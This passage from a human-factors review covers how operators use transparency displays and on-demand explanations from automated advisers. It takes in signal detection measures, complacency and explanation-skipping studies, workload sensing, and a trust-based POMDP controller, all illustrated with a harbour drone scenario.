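In the first experiment, students accepted 88 per cent of correct plans with the low display, 92 per cent with the high display and 91 per cent when they could choose. An operator can accept more correct plans just by agreeing more often, so the researchers also used two measures from signal detection theory. In these measures, H is the share of correct plans a person accepts, F is the share of wrong plans they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, with z(0.5) = 0.

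d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is higher when a person is better at telling correct plans from wrong ones. Bias, c, is more negative when the person is more inclined to agree.

Suppose one harbour operator accepts 90 per cent of correct plans and 40 per cent of wrong ones, and a second accepts 95 and 54 per cent. Both have a d′ of about 1.5, but c is about −0.5 for the first operator and −0.9 for the second. If 80 of 100 plans are correct, the second operator makes about 85 right decisions and the first makes 84, but the second also sends out about 11 wrong plans, compared with eight for the first.

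In the first experiment, the students' sensitivity, or ability to tell right plans from wrong ones, did not differ reliably between the displays. More transparency made them agree more, with bias going from −0.30 with the low display to −0.42 with a choice and −0.48 with the high display. They did not reject wrong plans more often with more transparency, and the rejection rate was, if anything, highest with the low display.

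The second experiment gave a similar result for choice. Students accepted more correct plans when they had a choice than with the fixed low display (p = .02), but they did not reject more wrong ones, and the overall test for sensitivity was not significant (p = .07). Correct decisions were faster with the fixed high display than with the fixed low one (p = .01). Decision times with a choice did not differ reliably from either.

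Having to choose may have taken some effort. Students in the first experiment rated their workload higher after the block with a choice than after the fixed block (p = .02). But the fixed block mixed low and high displays, and students rated it only once, at the end. In the second experiment, which collected a rating after every mission, workload ratings did not differ reliably between displays.

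In the second experiment, students trusted the system more when they could choose how much detail to see than when they had the low-detail display (p = .03). They trusted it about as much with the fixed high-detail display as when they could choose, so they may have been responding to the detail rather than the freedom to choose it.

### How far the null result reaches

The fixed high display did not reliably improve sensitivity in either experiment. If a full explanation does not improve decisions, the option to open it is unlikely to help, so the first experiment is a poor test of whether operators do better when they can ask for more detail. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the preview, or the constant switching between displays, may have stopped students from learning to use the detail.

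To find out whether the high display normally helps, they pooled their two experiments with four earlier ones that used the same or a very similar task. Their statistical model allowed the true effect to vary between experiments and gave more weight to the more precise ones. On average, the fixed high display improved sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and raised trust and usability ratings. Sensitivity improved because students accepted more of the correct plans. They did not reject more of the wrong ones, and their bias towards agreeing increased.

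In a recent experiment from the laboratory, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested 131 students with an adviser that was right 75 per cent of the time. As is usual in these experiments, the high-transparency display improved sensitivity, speed, workload, trust and usability, but students were no better at rejecting wrong plans. A meta-analysis of transparency experiments, described in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found a large average benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed.

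The second of the 2025 experiments fits this pattern better than the first. Its confidence interval for the high display's effect on sensitivity, taken alone, excludes zero, although the overall test of all three displays was not significant. The detail therefore probably helped a little, which makes the lack of a gain from letting operators choose informative.

This result does not mean much, though, because the test had low statistical power. The students opened the detail on 43 per cent of missions. If the detail helps equally on every mission, offering a choice should bring a little under half the benefit of showing it permanently. The results for accepting correct plans roughly fit that pattern. Compared with the low display, the gain was 0.46 standard deviations with the fixed high display and 0.25 with a choice. The researchers had calculated that 73 participants would give them a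 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.43. Even with 88 participants, the chance of detecting an effect half that size is only about 50 per cent.

Letting people choose when to see more detail is justified only if it does better than this, either because they open the detail on the missions where it helps most or because they read it more carefully. The results show no sign that it did. The researchers also couldn't check directly whether students decided better when they asked for detail, because students asked more often on harder missions.

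The experiments also did not test the main reason for hiding detail, which is to save attention for other work. The students had only one task. The harbour operator has four other vehicles to watch, and a choice that brings no benefit in a single task might still help there if it keeps the screen clear. It might equally do harm if a busy operator never asks for detail. The students could show only all of the detail or none of it, whereas a harbour operator could open just the line about the camera. Finally, the students were still improving when the experiments ended, and experienced operators may know better when to look.

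### Helping people to ask at the right time

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest giving people a difficulty score for each mission, perhaps based on their own past performance, to help them judge when they need more information. Allied IMPACT, an international system in which one person supervises more than a dozen vehicles, instead notifies the operator when something has changed and an explanation is ready. Its developers describe this feature in a paper in the workshop volume from Madumal and colleagues, but do not report a test of whether it helps.

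In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, about half of the students saw a note with each recommendation saying that the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90 or 60 per cent. Overall, they did no better than students without the note. When the adviser was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more wrong plans, but they also rejected more correct ones. The researchers had hoped that low confidence would prompt students to look for the error in the detailed display, but the note had much the same effect on accuracy whether the display showed little or much detail. On the harbour console, such a note would only reassure the operator, since the agent would be highly confident in Plan A despite the failed camera.

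Another option is to withhold the recommendation so that people have more reason to study the information. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tried this with 142 students and a similar task. Without a recommendation, students were slightly better at spotting errors in the system's information (94 per cent correct, against 93), but they chose the right vehicle less often (85 per cent, against 89). The extra information improved their choice of vehicle only when a recommendation came with it, but the difference between its effects with and without a recommendation was not statistically significant.

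In the same experiment, one group saw only the adviser's final scores for each vehicle, and another also saw how it had calculated them. The group that saw the calculations decided faster, in 15.7 seconds against 19.9, and reported less workload. Students with no extra information were faster still, at 14.2 seconds. A partial explanation can apparently take longer to use than a full one, perhaps because people have to work out the missing part. An on-demand display that shows a partial summary before the operator asks for more could have this problem.

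It may be better to show the system's assumptions first. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people who checked the work of AI agents that operate a computer. With the paper's new interface, which stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Similarly, the harbour console could show under Plan A that the plan assumes a working thermal camera, so the operator would not need to know what to ask for.

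Training could also change what people do when given a choice. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, made participants gather a lot of evidence about ships' movements and use a machine-learning aid, then let them decide how much evidence to gather and whether to use the aid. Participants gathered less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but they did better than on trials without the aid. That comparison cannot separate the benefit of the training from the benefit of the aid.

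Some people may gain little from more detail, whether they ask for it or see it automatically. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), another experiment with uncrewed vehicles, greater transparency improved accuracy only for participants with better control of their attention. Letting operators ask for detail would suit these differences if the people who benefit were also the ones who asked, but nobody has yet tested this.

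### The direct comparisons side by side

The table gives the result of asking or choosing relative to each alternative. "No difference" means no statistically reliable difference.

| Experiment | Compared with | Accuracy | Time | Workload | Trust | Preference or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vered and colleagues, early version, 36 students | The same information in a fixed order | No difference | About 15% faster | No score given | Higher | No difference in usability |
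| Taylor and colleagues, 30 drivers | "What" and "why" together | Not measured; drivers obeyed 96% of requests overall | No difference in takeover time | More effort; no difference overall | No difference in ratings | 12 preferred on-demand, 18 the full message |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, first experiment, 73 students | Fixed low | Accepted more correct plans; no difference in sensitivity | No difference | Higher than in a block mixing low and high | No difference from the mixed block | Chose high on 39% of missions |
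| The same | Fixed high | No difference | No difference | As above | As above | As above |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, second experiment, 88 students | Fixed low | Accepted more correct plans; no difference in sensitivity | No difference | No difference | Higher | Chose high on 43% of missions |
| The same | Fixed high | No difference | No difference | No difference | No difference | As above |

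## Do operators skip information when it matters most?

Students who could choose their level of detail opened it on about four missions in ten. That average includes both missions where the detail could have exposed an error and missions where there was nothing to find. The harbour operator needs the detail on the one night when the camera has failed, but arguably won't look then. Asking takes effort, which is hardest to spare when four other vehicles need attention, and an operator who doesn't suspect an error has no reason to open the line that would reveal it.

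Gregor and Benbasat took a similar view in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, a 1999 review of research on knowledge-based systems, which are programs that apply stored expertise to a problem. Users seemed to skip explanations that took too much effort to get. The review concluded that explanations are important to users who notice something odd, want to learn, or need a specific fact to solve the problem. An operator about to approve Plan A is in none of those situations, because the plan looks normal and nothing on the console suggests that a fact is missing.

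### When opening the detail pays

A small model makes the argument exact. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Opening the detail pays if

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that the detail reveals the error, L is the loss the operator avoids by catching it, and c is the loss from looking, in the same units as L. In the table, d is 0.6 and L is 100.

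| Situation | p, as the operator sees it | Expected gain from looking | Cost of looking | Does looking seem to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | 0.10 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| Quiet night, after a long run of good advice | 0.02 | 1.2 | 4 | No |
| Four other vehicles need attention | 0.10 | 6 | 10 | No |
| The same, but the operator remembers the technician's remark | 0.50 | 30 | 10 | Yes |

The operator skips the detail in the second and third rows, but for different reasons. After the run of good advice, the operator believes that p is 0.02. If p is still 0.10, looking would gain 6 and take time worth 4, so skipping is a mistake. On the busy night, the operator's estimate is right and the time is worth more elsewhere, so skipping is reasonable even if Plan A turns out to be wrong that night. Both skips would look the same in a log of mouse clicks. A better estimate of p would prevent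 the mistake, but the busy operator needs detail that is quicker to read or more likely to reveal an error.

A run of good advice is weak evidence that p has fallen. An agent that is wrong one time in ten has about a 12 per cent chance of being right 20 times in a row. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how the operator's estimate of p can drift during such a run. Correct advice raises trust, so the operator checks less. Because the advice is usually right, checking less usually does no harm, which encourages the operator to check even less. They found that a failure of the automation has a stronger effect than a run of successes.

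People seem to weigh the effort of using an explanation against its value. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied both. When the task was hard to do without the explanation, people used the explanation and accepted less wrong advice. They accepted more wrong advice when the explanation was hard to understand, and less when a correct answer earned a bonus. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people who stood to lose money spent 40 per cent longer on their own first decision and 10 per cent longer considering the AI's advice. The evidence on stakes is mixed, however, since higher risk did not reliably change what information students opened in the experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues.

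Time pressure seems to make people rely more on AI advice. In the same 2024 experiment, it made them rely on the AI more but less appropriately, and their accuracy fell. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a small shift in the same direction in a pathology task, where average agreement with the AI's advice was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Relying on advice can be the right response when time is short. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller (2009) with a highly reliable aid. When people had enough time, they tended to ignore the aid's recommendations and did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow the recommendations and did as well as the aid or better. In the model's terms, p was low and c was high, so people lost nothing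 by accepting the advice unchecked.

### How much an unseen reason can matter

The convoy experiments on complacency, which means trusting automation without checking it enough, give an idea of the harm that skipping information could do (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017, *Agent Reasoning Transparency*). In the first experiment, each of the 60 participants received 18 suggested route changes, six of them wrong. As at the harbour, the clue that a suggestion was wrong came from outside the agent, in messages from a commander.

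People who saw only the suggestions accepted 3.25 of the six wrong ones on average. Those who also saw the agent's reason accepted 1.14, and those who saw the reason and the age of the information accepted 2.65. Eight people accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those people had seen only the suggestions.

The experiment did not measure skipping, because participants could not hide the reason or ask for it. But an operator who leaves the reason closed sees much the same as the group that never had it, and that group accepted about two more wrong suggestions in six than the group that did. They weren't short of time, because the simulation paused once they had acknowledged a suggestion. Many of them had received the commander's message but didn't connect it with the route in front of them. The harbour operator has to make the same kind of connection between the technician's remark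 and Plan A.

### Opening everything and still missing the error

Manzey's 2012 experiments come closer to a direct test, because the researchers hid the information and logged every request for it. In the first, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, they had to order the right repair while recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking an icon that appeared about twice a minute. Forty-two had an automated aid that diagnosed each fault. Readings from the tanks and valves stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses.

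The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly, and the students kept checking its diagnoses. They opened 93.5 per cent of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, but gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential. They skipped more when checking was harder, completing 97.6 per cent of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1 per cent for the most complex, which also required them to try out actions on the system. Students whose aid would carry out the repair for them skipped the most steps on these complex faults.

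When the aid then gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students accepted it, although 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Only seven of the 18 had skipped something they needed to check. The other 11 had opened every reading that contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, whereas those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

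So d can be lower than a designer would expect. Of the students who opened everything they needed, at least 31 per cent still missed the error (11 of at most 35, since 24 students caught it). These readings directly contradicted the aid, but the harbour console's line about the thermal camera contradicts nothing until the operator remembers what the technician said.

In earlier experiments with the same kind of simulation, summarised in Manzey's paper, skipped checks played a larger part in participants' errors. Between 21 and 75 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, mostly without verifying it properly. Only a minority of those who had checked everything made the mistake. The 2012 students may have been unusually diligent after about half a day of training and an explicit warning. They also opened raw data about the capsule rather than the aid's reasoning, so the result applies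 to on-demand transparency only by analogy.

### Checking too much

People can also look at information more often than is worthwhile. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, gave students a quality-control task with an alarm that flagged faulty containers, alongside mental arithmetic that also earned points. Between 10 and 90 per cent of the alarms were correct, depending on the group. In the first experiment, students could not check the alarms. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were correct, 16 of 35 students ended up ignoring more than nine alarms in ten, an extreme form of the cry-wolf effect.

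In a second experiment, 80 other students could check any alarm against reliable data. Checking took about eight seconds and interrupted their arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Students checked most alarms even when 90 per cent were false. When 90 per cent were correct, they checked far fewer and most often obeyed without checking.

The points system allows a rough test of the model. A wrong decision left a student four points worse off than a right one. In both these groups, the obvious response (ignoring the alarm in one, obeying it in the other) was wrong 10 per cent of the time, so a check was worth about 0.4 points (0.1 × 1 × 4). At the speed students worked in the first experiment, eight seconds of arithmetic earned a little over one point. Skipping the check was reasonable in both groups, yet students skipped readily only when it meant going along with the alarm.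 The harbour operator is in a similar position, because skipping the detail means going along with advice that is usually right.

In a third experiment, with 60 students, raising the time for a check to about 14 seconds made little difference. In the fourth, adding another task did change how students responded to alarms. Competing work may therefore matter more than the length of the check, so saving the operator a click or two may not be enough. Unlike most operators in the field, these students also knew accurately how often the alarm was right, because they had practised on 100 containers with feedback and the researchers had then told them the figure.

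### What people do with an AI's explanation

Online studies suggest that people read AI explanations much less closely. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Each participant made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer. Among people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent missed it. In 44.8 per cent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the step showing the AI's suggestion. They took a little over half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed.

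Carelessness alone does not explain this. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case of the set, and the AI had agreed with every participant who saw it, so they had little to gain by reading on. People who made their final choice in under two seconds were also right more often (75 per cent of the time) than those who took more than 20 seconds (67 per cent), perhaps because harder cases took longer. But agreement also makes the harbour case dangerous. If the operator already thinks the faster drone is the obvious choice and the agent recommends it, nothing prompts the operator to read the agent's reasons.

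In a clinical decision task reported in *Fool Me Once?* (2024), participants spent no more time on cases with incorrect explanations than on cases with correct ones. Reading an explanation can also do harm, which the model does not account for. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a large language model. People relied on the AI's predictions more when they saw an explanation, and much of the increase came on trials where the prediction was wrong. Their overall accuracy did not meaningfully change.

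When people do ask questions, the display often lacks the answer. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) logged the questions participants asked two conversational assistants about an AI's explanations. Participants asked about 12 questions each in roughly seven minutes, but the displayed explanation could not answer 77.5 per cent of them. Some participants, for example, asked what action to take, but the explanation only ranked the factors behind a prediction.

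Logs from everyday use could show how often people open collapsed detail outside experiments. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) describes a dataset of such logs from Asta, a set of AI tools for researchers. The logs record when users expand report sections that start out collapsed. But those sections are part of the answer, so opening one is different from checking the reasoning behind the answer.

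Few of these studies measure whether operators skip information when it matters. The life-support experiment shows most clearly what people open when the advice is wrong, although each student met only one such case. It supports part of the argument, since seven of the 42 students accepted a wrong diagnosis without making all the necessary checks. More students looked at the information but failed to take it in, and making it easier to open would not solve that problem.

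### Alerts and cues

If operators don't ask for information because nothing seems wrong, the system can alert them when something goes wrong. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) shows how to program this. A BDI agent is software organised around beliefs (what it takes to be true), desires (what it aims to bring about) and intentions (what it is currently doing). The designer adds rules that each link a state of the world to a new task for the agent. In the paper's example, a drone with a failed engine lands and parks itself. Once it registers that it has parked, a rule makes it send its location to a human teammate without being asked.

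Archibald and colleagues used model checking, an automated search through every state a program can reach, to confirm that the new task always follows. They did not test whether people notice such messages or act on them. The agent can flag only what is in its records, which do not include the fault in Drone 1's camera.

An alert can also be less specific, such as a mark beside Plan A to show that the detail is worth opening. False alarms limit how useful such a mark can be. Suppose it appears on 80 per cent of wrong plans and 10 per cent of right ones. If one plan in ten is wrong, a marked plan has a 47 per cent chance of being wrong. Opening the detail is then worth 28 in the model's units, far more than the 10 units lost by opening it on a busy night. If only one plan in 50 is wrong, a marked plan has a 14 per cent chance of being wrong, and opening the detail is worth about 8. That is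 still more than the 4 units lost on a quiet night but less than the 10 lost on a busy one, so a busy operator would have good reason to ignore the mark.

The absence of a mark also affects what the operator does. When one plan in ten is wrong, an unmarked plan still has a 2.4 per cent chance of being wrong, which makes looking worth about 1.4. The operator sensibly approves it unread, and in every 100 plans, two wrong ones go ahead. Plan A would be one of them, because the agent has no record of the fault.

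The alarm experiments suggest that operators should have a quick way to check each alert, since this kept most students from ignoring an alarm that was usually wrong. But checking took time from their other work. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, students who could check completed about 61 arithmetic tasks per block, compared with about 75 for students in the experiment without checks.

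### A minimum that nobody can hide

Another remedy is to keep one or two facts on the screen at every level of detail, whether the operator or the system selects the level. Gregor and Benbasat recommend providing explanations automatically when they don't get in the user's way. Keeping the facts on screen reduces c to the time it takes to read a few words, and the operator sees them even without suspecting a problem.

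The convoy results support keeping this minimum very short, since adding the age of the information removed most of the benefit of giving a reason. On the harbour console, "needs thermal camera" would be a good candidate because it states an assumption that the operator may know to be false. "Fastest drone available" is just as short but would not help.

A permanent line gives the operator more to read on every plan, including the many for which it is irrelevant, and the designer has to guess in advance which fact will matter. After seeing the same words beside 200 sound plans, the operator may also look at them without taking them in, as the students in the life-support experiment did with readings that contradicted the aid. The console could make the line rarer and more noticeable by showing it only when nobody has confirmed the camera during the current shift, but someone would then have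 to carry out and record those checks.

### Making the operator think first

Forcing designs make operators give a recommendation some thought before they can accept it. One of the effective but unpopular designs that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested in 2021 made people decide for themselves before they saw the AI's advice.

Results for this two-step procedure have varied. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which it improved the joint performance of people and AI, and a 2022 study in which it made people less likely to agree with the AI. All participants in their own analysis decided first, but most still skimmed the explanation. Accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent on the first choice to 72.3 per cent on the final one, about the same as the AI alone (73 per cent). The analysis had no comparison group without the first step, so the procedure may still have helped.

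A forcing design makes the operator incur c every time. With the figures from the table, compulsory reading adds up to 400 units over 100 plans on quiet nights. It saves 600 if ten of the plans are wrong, but only 120 if two are. On busy nights the total rises to 1,000, more than the saving in either case. A designer could require reading only for decisions with a large L, such as sending a drone to intercept an unidentified boat, and let the operator approve routine patrols with one click.

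Training can correct the operator's estimate of p without adding a step to each decision. In the earlier life-support experiments, participants who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. Instructors could therefore include a few wrong recommendations in practice sessions. This takes training time, and if the staged errors are more common than real ones, operators may later check more than the risk justifies.

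Making operators open information also doesn't guarantee that they take it in, since 11 students opened all the contradictory readings and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Requiring an answer to a question might work better than requiring a click. For example, the operator could have to name the sensor Plan A depends on before approving it, which might remind them of the technician's remark. None of the experiments described here tested such a question, and on the night of the unlit boat, answering it would take several seconds of the operator's one minute.

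## How can a system estimate workload and choose what to show?

Adaptive transparency is meant to use the operator's time more selectively than a compulsory question on every plan. The harbour console would repeatedly measure something about the operator or the task, estimate workload or trust from that measurement, and use a rule to choose a display based on the estimate. The operator's reaction to each new display would affect the next measurement.

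Even a fairly good workload estimator can cause many unnecessary changes to the display. Suppose an operator is overloaded for one minute in ten, and the estimator correctly identifies 80 per cent of overloaded minutes and 80 per cent of normal ones. In 100 minutes, it flags eight of the ten overloaded minutes and 18 of the 90 normal ones. If the console hid the system's reasoning at every flag, 18 of the 26 flags would hide it when the operator had time to read it.

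### Signals from the body

Some workload signals are too slow for a one-minute decision. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reviews sensors for displays that adapt to their users. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, and researchers typically analyse it in 30-second windows, though some use three-second windows. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to track blood oxygen in the brain, which peaks five or six seconds after a brief stimulus. Heart rate reflects a change in workload immediately, but measures of heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, can lag by up to six minutes.

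With a six-minute lag, the harbour console would still be responding to the operator's workload from the quiet watch while the operator assessed Plan A. It might detect the overload only after the operator had approved the plan.

The pupil responds much faster, typically 100 to 200 milliseconds after mental processing begins, according to *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index*. But lighting, screen brightness, emotion, age and caffeine also affect its size. Screen brightness is a particular problem for an adaptive display, because hiding a bright panel could change the pupil measurement that the console uses to choose what to show next.

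No single signal fully measures an operator's workload. In *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*, Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues (2026) used eight methods to measure workload in 14 airline pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots corrected the aircraft's altitude while entering headings they had heard over the radio. In the easiest condition they entered each heading immediately, and in the hardest they entered the heading from three commands earlier.

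Heart rate was about eight beats a minute higher in the hardest condition than in the easiest. It distinguished the two easier conditions from the two harder ones, but not reliably within either group. One fNIRS measure distinguished every pair of conditions except the two easiest. EEG activity at the front of the head distinguished some levels. Neither where the pilots looked nor how quickly they reacted to altitude changes varied reliably with difficulty.

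These results are averages over five-minute blocks for a group of pilots. A console would need to classify one operator within seconds, which is harder because a short window is noisier and individuals differ. *FOCUS* (2026) notes that workload-related EEG patterns can vary between people, tasks and settings.

Workload estimates can be much more accurate for some people than for others. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) reports a model that estimates stress and effort from wearable sensors, tested on each of 21 people after training on the others. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for each category, ranged from 0.45 for one person to 0.98 for another, where guessing would give 0.5. A designer who looked only at average accuracy might not notice that the estimates could be no better than guessing for some operators.

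Comparing people with their own baselines may help a system estimate workload. *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload* reports on 72 US Air Force clinicians in simulated medical flights. A measure of beat-to-beat variation, adjusted for each person's resting level, was the only heart or motion measure that tracked the clinicians' ratings of mental demand and time pressure. On the harbour console, this would mean recording each operator's heartbeat at rest before the shift.

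### Speech, cameras and task models

A system can estimate workload from an operator's speech, using a microphone instead of sensors on the body. The estimator in *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* analyses the last five seconds of audio and updates every second. It measures loudness, pitch, speaking rate and how much of the audio contains speech, and a neural network turns these into a score. If nobody speaks, the score is zero, so the estimator cannot detect when a silent operator is struggling.

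The researchers tested it on 30 people who supervised a simulated drone and answered radio calls. For people outside the training data, its average error was about 12 per cent of the expected score under high workload, 23 per cent under normal workload and 113 per cent under low workload. These figures include only the windows in which the voice detector and the expected score agreed on whether the person was speaking. Across all windows, the correlation between the estimates and the expected scores was only 0.08.

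The expected scores caused some of this disagreement. They came from IMPRINT Pro, a program that assigns fixed workload values to the parts of a task and adds them up over time. It calculated the scores as if everyone answered each call at a set moment, but some people answered late, missed calls or talked to themselves. When the two scores differed, the researchers often could not tell which was wrong.

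Task models can estimate workload without sensors, and a model driven by live events can respond as soon as an alarm appears. On the harbour console, it could raise the workload score when the sentry reports the unlit boat, before the operator's body reacts. But it would give a new operator and a veteran the same score, and would not detect that either was tired.

Cameras can capture some of these differences. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* describes a test with ten people who assembled gearboxes with a robot. The camera-based score was associated with features of the heart signal in seven of the nine people with complete data. The researchers call the score a behavioural proxy for workload because one of its components is how long people's hands hesitate.

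A system can also deal with delay by predicting workload. Giolando and Adams (2025), in *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, warn that estimates of current workload only let a system react to problems that have already occurred. With communication delays, this can lead to "adaptation thrashing", in which the system keeps changing too late to help.

Models trained on data from 64 people supervising a simulated aircraft predicted overall workload from four minutes of past estimates for seven components of workload. The predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with IMPRINT's values one minute ahead and 0.62 four minutes ahead. Assuming that workload would stay the same gave correlations of 0.54 and 0.14.

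The four-minute result may not carry over to a real watch, where events such as the appearance of an unlit boat don't follow a schedule. The experiment changed the workload every seven and a half minutes in one of three fixed orders, and Giolando and Adams attribute the accuracy at four minutes partly to a repeating pattern in the data. The study also scored its predictions against IMPRINT, so the predictions share any errors in that model.

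The table summarises how these sources might serve an adaptive display.

| Source | Delay | Main source of error | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Windows of 3 to 30 seconds | Patterns change with the task | Patterns vary between people |
| fNIRS | Peak after 5 to 6 seconds | Signals from elsewhere in the body | Brain activity can fall with practice |
| Heart rate | Almost none | Physical effort also raises it | Needs each person's resting level |
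| Heart rate variability | Up to 6 minutes | Measures often disagree | Needs each person's resting level |
| Pupil size | 0.1 to 0.2 seconds | Light and emotion | Age and caffeine affect it |
| Speech | 5-second window | Gives no evidence during silence | Larger errors for new speakers at normal and high workload |
| Response time | Available only after a response | Careful reading also takes time | People work at different speeds |
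| Task model | Almost none if linked to live events | People act late or miss events | Gives everyone the same score |

### A robot that advises on armour

The controller in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* relies only on how people act on advice. Kumar Akash, Griffon McMahon, Tahira Reid and Neera Jain of Purdue University tested it in an online game. Participants searched 15 buildings in each of three missions as fast as they could. Before they entered each building, a robot checked it for gunmen and recommended light or heavy armour.

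A search took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy armour. Participants in light armour lost another 20 seconds if they met gunmen. Half of the buildings had gunmen. The robot's advice was right 70 per cent of the time, though participants did not know this figure. Its errors were equally likely to be false alarms or missed gunmen.

The game had three levels of transparency. At the low level, the robot reported whether it had found gunmen and which armour to wear. The medium level added a bar showing how much danger its sensor had detected. The high level also included seven thermal images of the inside of the building, which people could check for themselves.

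To build the model, the researchers recruited 221 people and fixed one level of transparency for each mission. They excluded 25 people who took more than about 40 seconds over any response, because they suspected these people were not paying attention. The data from the other 196 gave the probabilities the controller needed.

### Estimating what nobody can see

The controller is based on a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In an ordinary Markov decision process, a controller takes an action, and the state of the world changes with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The controller receives a reward at each step and tries to maximise the total. In a POMDP, the controller can't observe the state directly. It receives observations that are more likely in some states than in others, and uses them to calculate a probability for each state. This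 set of probabilities is called the belief.

Here the hidden state consists of trust and workload, each either low or high. The observations are compliance and response time. An action combines the level of transparency with the robot's current advice and whether its previous advice was right. The controller can choose only the level of transparency.

After each response, the controller updates its belief:

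b′(s′) = p(o | s′) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ N

Here b(s) is the old belief in state s, and b′(s′) is the new belief in state s′. The sum over all the old states predicts how likely each new state is after action a. The controller multiplies this prediction by p(o | s′), the likelihood of the observed response o in that new state. N is the total of these products over all the new states, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add to one.

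For workload, the likelihood comes from two curves fitted to people's response times, one for low workload and one for high. Each combines a normal distribution with an exponential one, which gives it a long tail of slow responses. The average is about 0.7 seconds for the low-workload curve and 3.0 seconds for the high-workload curve. In the model, responses faster than about 1.2 seconds are more likely under low workload.

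At the start of a mission, the model assigns a 69 per cent probability to high workload. The table shows how this probability is updated for three possible response times. The table leaves out the transition step, which would allow for a change in workload between buildings.

| Response time | Likelihood if workload is low | Likelihood if workload is high | New chance of high workload |
|---|---|---|---|
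| 0.5 seconds | 0.921 | 0.087 | 17% |
| 1 second | 0.520 | 0.325 | 58% |
| 3 seconds | 0.0053 | 0.162 | 99% |

For the three-second response, the two products are 0.69 × 0.162 = 0.112 for high workload and 0.31 × 0.0053 = 0.0016 for low workload. The first is 99 per cent of their total, so a three-second response makes high workload almost certain, while a one-second response changes the estimate only modestly. In the model, people under high workload often respond within a second or two, but people under low workload very rarely take three seconds.

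The trust estimate changes even more abruptly. In the fitted model, people with high trust follow the advice 98 per cent of the time, and people with low trust reject it more than 99 per cent of the time. The chance that a person has high trust starts at 87 per cent. If we again leave out the transition step, one rejection lowers it to about 13 per cent, while one acceptance raises it above 99.9 per cent.

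So "trust" in this model is close to a record of whether the person followed the last piece of advice. Someone who trusts the robot appropriately should reject its advice when the images show the advice is wrong, but the model would count this as low trust. It would treat the harbour operator who rejected Plan A because of the camera the same as one who distrusted the agent in general.

### Weighing correct decisions against speed

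The reward has two parts, both measured as seconds lost:

R = ζ × R_T + (1 − ζ) × R_W

R_T is the negative of the expected time spent searching and recovering from injury, which depends on the choice of armour. R_W is the negative of the expected response time. The weight ζ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the choice of armour matters compared with the speed of the response.

With ζ at 0.50, a second lost through the choice of armour counts the same as a second spent responding, so the controller tries to minimise total time, which was also the participants' goal. At 0.91, time lost through the choice of armour counts about ten times as much as time spent responding, and at 0.95 it counts 19 times as much.

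The game's penalties imply the following average times for each choice.

| Robot's advice | If the person follows it | If the person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Heavy armour | 7 seconds | 17 seconds |

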